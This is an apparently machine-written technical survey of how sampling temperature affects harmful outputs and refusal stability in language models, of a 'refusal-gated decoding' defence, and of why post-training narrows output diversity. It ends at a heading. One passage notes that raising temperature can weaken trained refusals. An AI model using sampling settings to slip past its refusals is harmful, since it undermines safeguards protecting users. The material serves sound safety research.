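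Jones and colleagues therefore try to forecast the riskiest queries from a small test. They measure p for each test query instead of only recording whether one answer was harmful, so they get information even when every answer in the test was harmless. They then use a regularity from the statistics of extremes. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p for the riskiest query by a roughly constant factor.

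For example, suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries has p = 0.0001 and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 0.001. The tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p by 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the trend holds, −ln p falls to 5.2 at 10,000 queries (p = 0.006) and 3.9 at 100,000 (p = 0.02). In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

A Claude model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, the researchers measured the probability, p, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models would each give one particular harmful answer. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

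Across all settings, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. They were too low in 34% of cases, which is the dangerous kind of error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test queries, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk across a deployment can be high even when no single query has a high p. Small probabilities add up over many queries, as they do over repeated samples. Their forecasts rely on later queries resembling the test queries, and this assumption fails when users change their behaviour in response to the model. Most of the experiments also count only one exact wording of the harmful answer, so they understate the chance of harmful content in any wording.

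The forecasts of total risk assume sampling at T = 1, so the experiments don't show how much a lower temperature would help. By the arithmetic above, a lower temperature should reduce the risk from queries whose harmful answer is in the tail. But it would increase the risk from queries whose harmful answer is already the most likely, and a few such queries are enough to dominate the total.

### How temperature affects refusals

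After post-training, an assistant's likeliest answer to a harmful request is normally a refusal, and harmful answers are in the tail of the distribution. Lower temperatures should then make refusals more consistent.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested this with 876 harmful requests from two standard benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Four post-trained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature, giving 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

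Larsen's stability index is the share of answers to a prompt that have the most common label. If four of five answers are refusals and one is partial, the index is 0.8. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose answers don't all have the same label. With the temperature fixed and only the seed varying, the results were:

| Temperature | Mean stability index | Mean flip rate | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
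|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 | 7.8% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.959 | 13.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.950 | 16.8% | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.942 | 19.4% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

(The last four columns are flip rates.)

Greedy decoding should return the same answer every time, yet there were flips at temperature 0. Rounding differences on the graphics processors probably caused some of them. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers for only 154 prompts (17.6%). The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels to the identical answers for nine of those prompts. Part of the measured instability therefore doesn't come from the model's sampling entropy.

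Many flips also involve mild cases. When Larsen pooled all temperatures and seeds, 24.9% of prompts flipped. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced this to 11.4%. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1, the 112 requests for copyrighted text had a mean stability index of 0.568, while the 15 requests about self-harm had one of 0.990. The model's responses seem to vary most when people disagree about whether a request is harmful.

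A model that always complied would have a perfect stability index of 1, so a stable model can still be unsafe. Gemma 3 was the most stable of the four models but refused least often, in 78.5% of answers, while the less stable Qwen 3 refused in 92.5%. Low temperature does make test results more repeatable. For Llama 3.1, a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1.

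The rate of full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, though it should have been highest there if temperature simply weakened refusals. Larsen suggests that high-temperature answers may have been too incoherent to provide what the user asked for, but did not test this. Another possible explanation is that a higher temperature shifts probability towards refusals and partial answers on prompts where compliance is the most probable answer, as in the case where the most likely token is harmful. Llama 3.1 fully complied with 45.9% of the copyright requests, so the set probably included such prompts. Both effects could be present, and we can't separate them using the flip rates.

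### Keeping refusals at high temperature

Changing the sampling settings alone, with no change to the model itself, can weaken the safeguards that post-training added. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, propose a way to prevent this without giving up high-temperature sampling for ordinary requests. The software first checks how the model would begin its answer under greedy decoding:

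1. It generates a few tokens greedily and compares them, after each token, with a list of known openings of refusals. The word "I" could still turn into "I cannot", so the check continues.
2. As soon as the text no longer fits any opening on the list, the software discards these tokens and samples an answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
3. If the text continues to fit, the software completes the greedy answer and returns that refusal to the user.

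The first few tokens are enough because refusals tend to begin the same way. Of Qwen 2.5's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". The list of refusal openings combines common ones with others that the researchers extracted from each model's refusals. They kept an extracted opening only if at least 98% of the training answers that began with it were refusals.

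The software uses the greedy tokens only to decide whether to sample, and none of them remain in a sampled answer. When it releases a prompt to sampling, the distribution of answers is therefore exactly what it would have been without the check, whereas lowering the temperature for the whole answer would change that distribution. The software also reuses the model's calculations for the prompt, which keeps the delay short.

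Howard and colleagues tested seven post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 prompts, half of which called for a refusal and half for an answer. The researchers identified the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each prompt at T = 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. A majority vote of three classifiers determined whether each answer was a refusal, and it matched the human majority on 45 of 50 checked answers.

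At T = 2.0, ordinary sampling preserved an average of 91.9% of the refusals from greedy decoding, and refusal-gated decoding preserved 98.3%. Ordinary sampling did worst with Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) on prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, where it preserved 84.0%. Refusal-gated decoding preserved 96.1% with the same model.

The check helps more over repeated draws. Under ordinary sampling at T = 2.0, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. With the check, the range was 1.5% to 11.9%. If the check recognises the refusal, the software returns the same greedy refusal every time, so extra draws don't add chances of failure.

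For prompts that the models did not refuse, the check raised the median response time by only 2.2% to 4.3%, whereas generating a full greedy answer first almost doubled it. A variant skips the check when the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt clearly predict an answer or a refusal, and it added at most 0.5%.

The method also kept nearly all the variety, leaving high-temperature sampling unchanged for at least 98.1% of the prompts that the models did not refuse under greedy decoding. Classifiers that screen prompts for danger preserved a similar share of refusals, but one of them used greedy decoding for 77% of the JailbreakBench prompts that Llama did not refuse.

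When Qwen 2.5 was sampled at a higher temperature, most of the added entropy went into other ways of refusing harmful prompts. On harmful prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, standard refusal openings fell from 72.5% of ordinary samples at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2, while coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%.

The experiment also bears on Larsen's puzzle. On the 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts, Llama 3.1 refused 73.7% under greedy decoding and 75.7% with refusal-gated decoding at T = 2. The increase must come from prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding but sometimes refused when sampled. So a higher temperature can add refusals as well as remove them, although this doesn't show that it did so in Larsen's data.

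The check keeps the greedy decision even when it is wrong, so it also preserves refusals of harmless requests. At T = 2, models using the check answered 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points fewer of the prompts that deserved an answer than they did under ordinary sampling. The software can also miss a refusal with an unusual opening. It missed 20% of Qwen 2.5's greedy refusals, but about four fifths of the samples for those prompts were refusals anyway.

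The check also doesn't filter the answers it releases. Among prompts with a harmless greedy answer, 0.7% to 1.4% of the ordinary samples at T = 2 were harmful, depending on the model. Howard and colleagues consider this a low risk. That is true for a single answer, but over 100 such prompts with one answer each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 51% to 76%.

All these results concern models that have learned to refuse. Refusal-gated decoding preserves the refusals a model learned in post-training, but it adds no protection on a harmful prompt that the model already answers under greedy decoding. A base model has no trained refusals to preserve. Its most likely continuation of a harmful text is usually more harmful text, so refusal-gated decoding would use ordinary sampling on almost every harmful prompt and leave the probability of harmful output unchanged.

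## How much variety does post-training remove, and at which stage?

Post-training teaches a model to refuse some prompts, but it also reduces the variety of its answers to harmless ones. The pseudonymous researcher janus drew attention to this in November 2022 in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse here means that a model mostly gives a few answers even though many others would be as good. The post compares davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

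### The 2022 debate

At T = 1, text-davinci-002 answered "Are bugs real?" in almost the same way each time: there is no one answer, and it is up to the individual to decide. It gave many tokens in this reply a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Rewording the request often changed the favourite, but the favourite usually received between 10% and 70% of the probability, compared with about 1% under an even spread. When the prompt presented the number as the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. It produced a fairly flat distribution only when the prompt imitated a Python programming session.

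Raising the sampling temperature did not bring back the variety lost in the extra training. Some people had suggested to janus that the training had only lowered the model's effective temperature, in which case a higher sampling temperature should have restored the variety. At T = 1.4 little changed. At T = 1.9 the text soon broke down into nonsense, but it still followed the "no one answer" pattern up to the first nonsensical token.

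A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 100,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%. At T = 1.4, the sensible alternatives' share rises to 6.5%. At T = 1.9, it is still only 8.5%, while the nonsensical tokens' share is 59%.

Janus also edited the replies partway through and let the model continue greedily. In one test, the edited reply said that people believe in bugs only because they mistake shadows for substance, but it still ended with exactly the same sentence as before. Janus found nothing comparable in davinci, even at low temperatures.

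These examples are hand-picked, and at least one depends on the exact prompt. When a reader gave text-davinci-002 just the question about bugs, only about 36% of the probability went to "no simple answer" replies. About half of the replies simply said that bugs are real.

The post originally attributed mode collapse to RLHF, including in its title. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 and its predecessor, text-davinci-001, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than RLHF. The training data were human-written answers and model outputs that human raters had given the top score. The first model in the series trained with RLHF was text-davinci-003, released after the post. The post's evidence therefore concerns SFT, although many readers had taken it as evidence about RLHF.

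Janus kept the observations and pointed to other cases in which RLHF did seem to be responsible. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, recalled a model that his team had accidentally trained too hard for positive sentiment. Its text ended up describing a wedding party, whatever the prompt. But that model was overtrained on a crude reward, so it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply by other researchers at Conjecture, the company where janus had done the work, compared text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and their base model, code-davinci-002. The researchers first used two of janus's prompts for a random integer, one written as a question and answer and the other as a chat with an assistant. On the question-and-answer prompt, the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, did not collapse onto 97. Two other prompts imitated a Python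 session and a command line, and all three models responded with numbers from 1 to 100. The base model's entropy was not consistently higher across these four prompts, and it was the lowest of the three on another prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random".

The entropy measurements were rough because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities only for the most likely tokens. On the prompt where the base model had the lowest entropy, text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer with a number, which weakened the comparison.

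The researchers also repeated a story prompt about a lawyer whom an AI system hires. janus had found that the lawyer kept leaving just as the story got going in text-davinci-002's continuations. Of the reply's ten continuations from davinci, six had the lawyer leave and three fell into endless repetition. But these were sampled at T = 0.3, which narrows any model's output, so they don't show that davinci would behave this way at T = 1.

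The reply also gives a theoretical reason to expect less collapse from RLHF. The KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, keeps the model close to its starting point and so limits the change in entropy. The researchers conceded that this limit may be too loose to matter in practice. They later added that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy after RLHF.

One commenter objected that next-token entropy is the wrong measure of variety, because a model can have many plausible words to choose from at every step and still end every story at a wedding party. The commenter proposed comparing the embeddings of whole texts instead. One of the researchers had tried this but stopped because the embeddings placed similar texts far apart.

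The reply covers only a few prompts and one series of models, so it supports only the conclusion that RLHF need not cause more collapse than SFT. It does not show that post-training preserves variety.

In another comment, from the discussion of Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), the commenter called the loss of entropy across many domains "clearly true and intentional" and said that raising the temperature cannot reverse it, but disputed its importance. The commenter thought that almost all the differences came from supervised fine-tuning, and that janus's wider claims about RLHF rested on cherry-picked examples or lacked data.

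The word "intentional" makes sense for questions of fact. If a model estimates that a claim has an 80% chance of being true, its developers want it to answer "probably" every time rather than "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest. Always answering "probably" has less entropy and gives the user more information. This argument doesn't apply to a request for a random number or a story.

### Thirteen checkpoints of one model

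Later studies, as Karouzos and colleagues describe them, disagreed about which stage caused the loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. Others attributed the loss in stories to DPO and the loss in reasoning to SFT. None of these studies separated the effect of the training method from the effect of the data used with it.

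Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of Olmo 3's public checkpoints: the base model, three stages of a reasoning version called Think, three stages of an assistant called Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. Think and Instruct both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, but on different data. Think's SFT examples came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT, and contained no reasoning traces.

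Each model produced 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which covered summarisation, programming, reasoning, following instructions, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. The researchers removed the reasoning traces before comparing the answers. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, relative to the base model's.

| | Think | Instruct |
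|---|---|---|
| Change at SFT (percentage points) | −62 | −38 |
| Change at DPO (percentage points) | −4 | −23 |
| Change at reinforcement learning (percentage points) | +4 | −5 |
| Share of the base model's diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93% on average.

Both versions lost about two thirds of their diversity, but nearly all of Think's loss came at SFT, while a large part of Instruct's came at DPO. DPO's effect depended heavily on the training before it. It removed little from Think because Think's diversity had already collapsed.

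The −38 for Instruct's SFT is the net effect of two rounds of SFT, because Instruct's developers started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. Diversity fell from 100% to 38% in the first round, then rose to 62% when they trained the model on the broader data. It fell again to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. The second round of SFT recovered about two fifths of the diversity that the first had removed, which is good evidence that SFT doesn't always narrow a model. But we can't tell how much diversity the broader data would have removed if Instruct had started from the base model.

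Some tasks also differ greatly from the average. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's diversity, compared with its average of 5%. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased Think's diversity. Among the RL-Zero models, the one rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

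On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of problems correctly at the first attempt, against 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A model that has changed little will also have kept most of its variety, so the earlier 93% figure doesn't show that reinforcement learning can replace the other stages with little loss. The comparison would be more informative if the RL-Zero models had been as accurate as Instruct and Think.

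Story writing shows the same trade-off. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains, was 6.9 for 16 stories from the base model and about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. An AI judge preferred Think and Instruct's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept almost all the variety, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

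The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might have led every sample to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the models answer directly by giving them an empty block of reasoning. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points, depending on the task, but on almost all tasks the answers became no more varied. Stories were the main exception, with a small increase of 0.046 in embedding distance. Olmo's developers had not trained the Think models to work without reasoning, so the test is somewhat artificial. Still, it suggests that training built the narrowing into the models' parameters and that changing the answer format won't undo it.

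### Lost errors and lost correct answers

A fall in diversity can be an improvement if the missing answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. Suppose the average distance falls from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers, and from 0.22 to 0.10 among correct answers. The drop among correct answers is 0.12, which is 60% of the total drop of 0.20. By this method, 60% of the loss is genuine narrowing and the other 40% comes from the removal of errors.

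| Task | Share of the lost diversity that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57% to 64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The last two rows depend on how programs are compared. The embeddings come from a model for ordinary text, which can rate two programs as similar even when they solve a problem differently. The researchers therefore also compared the syntax trees of correct programs, which show how a program's parts fit together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.53 for Think on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP. The size of the gap is uncertain because these are different problem sets. But Think's correct solutions do look more alike on this measure, even on the task where the embeddings show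 almost no genuine loss.

The base model gave about 8.5 correct answers out of 16 to a GSM8K problem, equivalent to 1.7 distinct answers by the Vendi score. The post-trained models gave about 15 correct answers, equivalent to only 1.3 to 1.6 distinct ones. The base model's lead would probably have been larger in a comparison of equal numbers of correct answers, because the Vendi score tends to rise with the number of answers.

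In mathematics, much of the variety that post-training removed consisted of mistakes, but the remaining correct answers also became more alike. The effect on how many problems a model can solve in many attempts is a question of knowledge coverage.

We can't make this split for stories or questions about values, because they have no list of correct answers. Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics. Some of the missing answers may have been incoherent or off-topic, and others may have expressed legitimate views, but we can't use embedding distance to identify which views disappeared.

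### Varied words, similar meanings

The Olmo 3 results fit the objection that next-token entropy misses repeated content. Averaged over all tasks, the embedding distance between answers fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues also measured vocabulary by counting the different words and word sequences in the answers and comparing the count with what a random draw would produce. This measure stayed the same or rose. In Think's stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

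The researchers conclude that post-trained models express much the same content in varied words. Part of the rise in varied wording may simply come from less repetition. Base models often get stuck repeating themselves at low temperatures, as davinci did in three of the ten lawyer stories, and repetitive text contains few different word sequences. Post-training may have stopped the repetition within each story while making the stories more like each other. In either case, someone who judged variety by vocabulary alone would have concluded that post-training increased it.

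For a third measure, Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another. On stories, each model's answers still tended to contradict each other. On the contested topics in PRISM, Think's answers also did, but Instruct's no longer did. Think may therefore have kept some range of opinion despite the steep fall in embedding distance, though the researchers could not determine whether the contradictions reflect different positions or mere inconsistency.

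All these results come from one family of 7-billion-parameter models and one sampling setting, T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Lowering the temperature can reduce the entropy of a narrow distribution by a larger proportion than that of a wide one. The four-token example (A to D) drops from 1.65 bits at T = 1 to 1.31 at T = 0.6, while a distribution with two tokens at 0.99 and 0.01 drops from 0.08 bits to 0.006. The narrow distribution therefore has about 5% of the wide one's entropy at T = 1 but less than 0.5% at T = 0.6. Embedding distance may behave differently, but the shares of 38% and 34% could well be higher at T = 1.

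### Branching factor and answer length

Yang, Li and Holtzman measured the narrowing with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. They found that post-training lowers it from the start of the answer, in some cases about tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. They also found that it often falls as a text goes on, because the words already written limit what can follow.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) argues that comparisons that ignore answer length are misleading. The arithmetic gives this objection some support. Suppose a base model writes 40 tokens with a branching factor of 3, and its post-trained version writes 300 tokens with a branching factor of 1.2. The entropy per token falls from 1.58 bits to 0.26, but the entropy of the whole answer rises from 63 bits to 79 because the answer is longer. If the branching factors were 12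 and 1.2, the post-trained answer would need to be 13.6 times as long as the base model's to have the same total entropy.

Answer length can also distort the average branching factor per token. If a model has a branching factor of 3 for the first 50 tokens and 1.5 after that, its average is 3 over a 50-token answer but 1.6 over a 500-token answer, because the longer answer includes more of the predictable later part. A fair comparison would use the same token positions in both models' answers. The fall from 12 to 1.2 is already there at the first few tokens, so length can't explain it.

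The objection is weaker against measures of meaning, because an answer can reach 79 bits through small wording choices alone and still make the same point every time.

Length could still affect embedding distance, since long answers to the same prompt may repeat the same content and so have similar embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues checked for this and found that output length did not explain which models were more diverse. They had also included summarisation because summaries have a limited length, and it was among the tasks that lost the most variety in meaning. The AI judge still preferred the post-trained summaries. On two sets of news articles, the win rate was 26% to 48% for the base model and 83% to 95% for Think and Instruct.

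## Why does post-training narrow the distribution?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a known best solution, so we can calculate how varied a perfectly trained model's outputs would be. That solution explains part of the narrowing. The rest depends on how training moves towards it, what raters like, which examples developers use for SFT, and which answers the base model already favoured.

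### The best trade-off between reward and penalty

Let P_ref(y) be the reference model's probability for a complete answer y, P(y) the new model's probability for it, and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximise

J = Σ P(y) r(y) − β Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / P_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the new model from the reference model, and β sets how much it costs. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

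J = −β Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / (P_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms P_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total, ζ, turns them into a probability distribution:

P*(y) = P_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / ζ

The objective is then J = β ln ζ − β KL(P ‖ P*). Training can't change ζ, so J is highest when the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, which happens only when P equals P*. DPO's loss is derived from the same optimum, so the result matters for both kinds of preference tuning.

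Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three answers, X, Y and Z. X and Y each earn a reward of 1.0, and Z earns 0.9.

| β | X | Y | Z | Entropy (bits per answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.606 | 0.303 | 0.091 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.039 | 1.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.657 | 0.328 | 0.015 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.000005 | 0.92 |

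Z is only slightly worse than X and Y, but at β = 0.01 it appears about once in 200,000 answers. X and Y keep their 2:1 ratio at every β, so the entropy never falls below about 0.92 bits.

With a KL penalty, every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But at β = 0.01, Z's probability is so low that hardly any user would ever see it, even though it is above zero.

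### Reward gaps and inherited preferences

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare pairs of answers, which removes ζ from the formula:

P*(y₁) / P*(y₂) = [P_ref(y₁) / P_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

The reward gap is in the exponent, so a small gap can produce a very large ratio between two answers' probabilities. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes one of two answers that started equally likely more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. A learned reward model will rarely give two stories exactly the same score, so at such a low β the optimal distribution for a story prompt puts nearly all its probability on one story.

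In RLVR, all correct answers usually earn the same reward. The exponential factor is then 1, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers stays what it was in the reference model, whatever β is. If the reference model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum. Lowering β removes more of the wrong answers but doesn't change the ratio between the two methods.

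GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity, since the optimum may still concentrate on one correct answer. But that concentration comes from the reference model. At its optimum, RLVR would remove errors and leave the relative shares of the correct answers unchanged, so any further narrowing among them must have another cause.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. In one of the paper's examples, one answer has a probability of about 1.7% under the reference model and a reward of 0.75, while another has a probability of about 0.26% and a reward of 1.0. The two are equally likely in the optimum at β = 0.132. At β = 0.5, the lower-reward answer is about four times as likely as the higher-reward one. At β = 0.01, the higher-reward answer is about ten billion times as likely. Both keep a substantial share only in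 a fairly narrow range of β, and that range would be different for another pair of answers.

### Reversing the KL penalty

The penalty above, called reverse KL, averages over the new model's answers. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead, so it heavily penalises dropping an answer that the reference model gives often. Many researchers therefore expected forward KL to preserve more variety.

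According to GX-Chen and colleagues, that expectation comes from problems where the fitted distribution has a restricted shape, such as a single bell curve that has to approximate two peaks. With reverse KL the curve settles on one peak, and with forward KL it spreads over both. A language model is flexible enough to fit two peaks in either case. What matters is the distribution that the reward and the penalty jointly define, which for forward KL is

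P*(y) = β P_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Under the forward KL formula, Z keeps 3.4% of the probability at β = 0.05, compared with 1.5% under reverse KL, and 0.9% at β = 0.01, compared with 0.0005%. Forward KL therefore lowers the probability of an answer with a slightly lower reward much less. But Z's probability still falls to zero as β approaches zero. The ratio of X to Y also remains exactly 2:1, so changing the direction of the penalty can't correct the reference model's preference between equally good answers.

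### Collapse on the way to the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, the model trained with the ordinary method ended up giving only one answer in every run but one. In most runs that answer was "1", which the starting model already preferred.

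The formula for the optimum doesn't fully explain this result. Under the formula, the ratio of "1" to "2" should stay the same, so a run could collapse completely only if the ratio was already extreme at the start. The formula also can't explain a run that settles on "2", which was the less likely answer under the starting model. Something in training must have pushed these runs away from the optimum.

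Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They claim that maximising the average reward itself causes collapse, however well the model explores. They analyse a simplified model that has one adjustable score per answer and follows the gradient of the average reward in tiny steps. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

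d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

Each answer's push is multiplied by its probability, so a frequent good answer gains faster than an equally good rare one. Suppose X and Y now earn 1, Z is wrong and earns 0, and the starting probabilities are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.9, which gives X a push of 0.06 and Y a push of 0.03. Solving the equation shows that the ratio of X to Y rises from 2:1 to about 4:1 by the time Z falls to 1%, and to about 10:1 by the time Z falls to 0.1%.

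Sinha and colleagues say that this happens even when rewards are equal. It does for X and Y, but only because Z earns less. Without Z, every answer would earn the average, all the pushes would be zero and the ratio would stay at 2:1. As Z becomes rarer, the average reward approaches 1, so the drift slows. In this example the ratio keeps growing, but much more slowly than the exponential rate that Sinha and colleagues describe.

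The drift towards X comes from gradient ascent rather than the objective, since the average reward is 1 for any split between X and Y. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes the drift to the update rule. A KL penalty makes the 2:1 split the unique optimum again, so with enough training it would reverse the drift. But at β = 0.001 the penalty is weak, and training may stop long before it has any effect. Sinha and colleagues accept that a KL penalty opposes the collapse, but say that developers have to tune it carefully.

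Chance can add to the drift. Each update uses a limited number of sampled answers, and if all the correct ones happen to be "2", the update raises only the probability of "2". This may be how some runs settled on the less likely number.

Training can also stop long before the model becomes as narrow as the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts with a learned reward model, then tested it on creative questions. With two standard algorithms, the semantic diversity score fell only from 0.220 to about 0.193. The average number of distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, changes within the margin of error. The starting model may already have been narrow, but this training came nowhere near an optimum with a ratio of 10^43 to 1.

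### Raters who prefer familiar text

The reward can favour typical answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they tend to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. They base this claim on findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and that easily processed text seems truer and better.

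They model the reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being typical, and use the base model's log-probability to measure how typical it is:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln P_ref(y)

Putting this into the formula for the optimum adds (α/β) ln P_ref(y) to the exponent, which is the same as multiplying by P_ref(y) to the power α/β. The result is

P*(y) ∝ P_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

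Among answers of equal quality, this is whole-text tempering at a temperature of 1/γ. X and Y are tied in quality, but they no longer keep their 2:1 ratio. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the ratio becomes 4:1. If α is four times β, γ is 5 and the ratio becomes 32:1, so X gets 97% of their combined probability. A weaker KL penalty skews the ratio further, because β is in the denominator of the formula for γ.

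The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* tests whether, in 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher probability under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. It estimates α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. The chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

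A broader test ran five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The rates were lowest on a dataset of summaries compared by people. GPT-4 judged the pairs in another dataset, so a high rate there is weak evidence about human psychology.

Both tests have trouble separating familiarity from quality. Probable text is often clearer and better organised, and equally correct answers can still differ in both, so some of the measured bias may be raters rightly preferring better writing. The tests also don't compare a model trained on biased preferences with one trained on corrected preferences, so they don't measure how much of the narrowing the bias causes.

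The estimate of α also can't be put directly into the formula for γ, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, doing so would give γ = 6.7, which is extreme sharpening. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for an answer of n tokens is instead 1 + α/(βn).

| Answer length | γ at β = 0.1 | γ at β = 0.01 |
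|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 3.85 |
| 300 tokens | 1.02 | 1.19 |

On this reading, typicality bias could noticeably reduce the variety of jokes and other short answers, but would have little effect on long ones unless β was very small. Because the bias enters through preference judgements, it can't directly explain a loss of variety during SFT. It could contribute indirectly if developers take their SFT examples from preference-tuned models.

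### Was the narrowing already in the base model?

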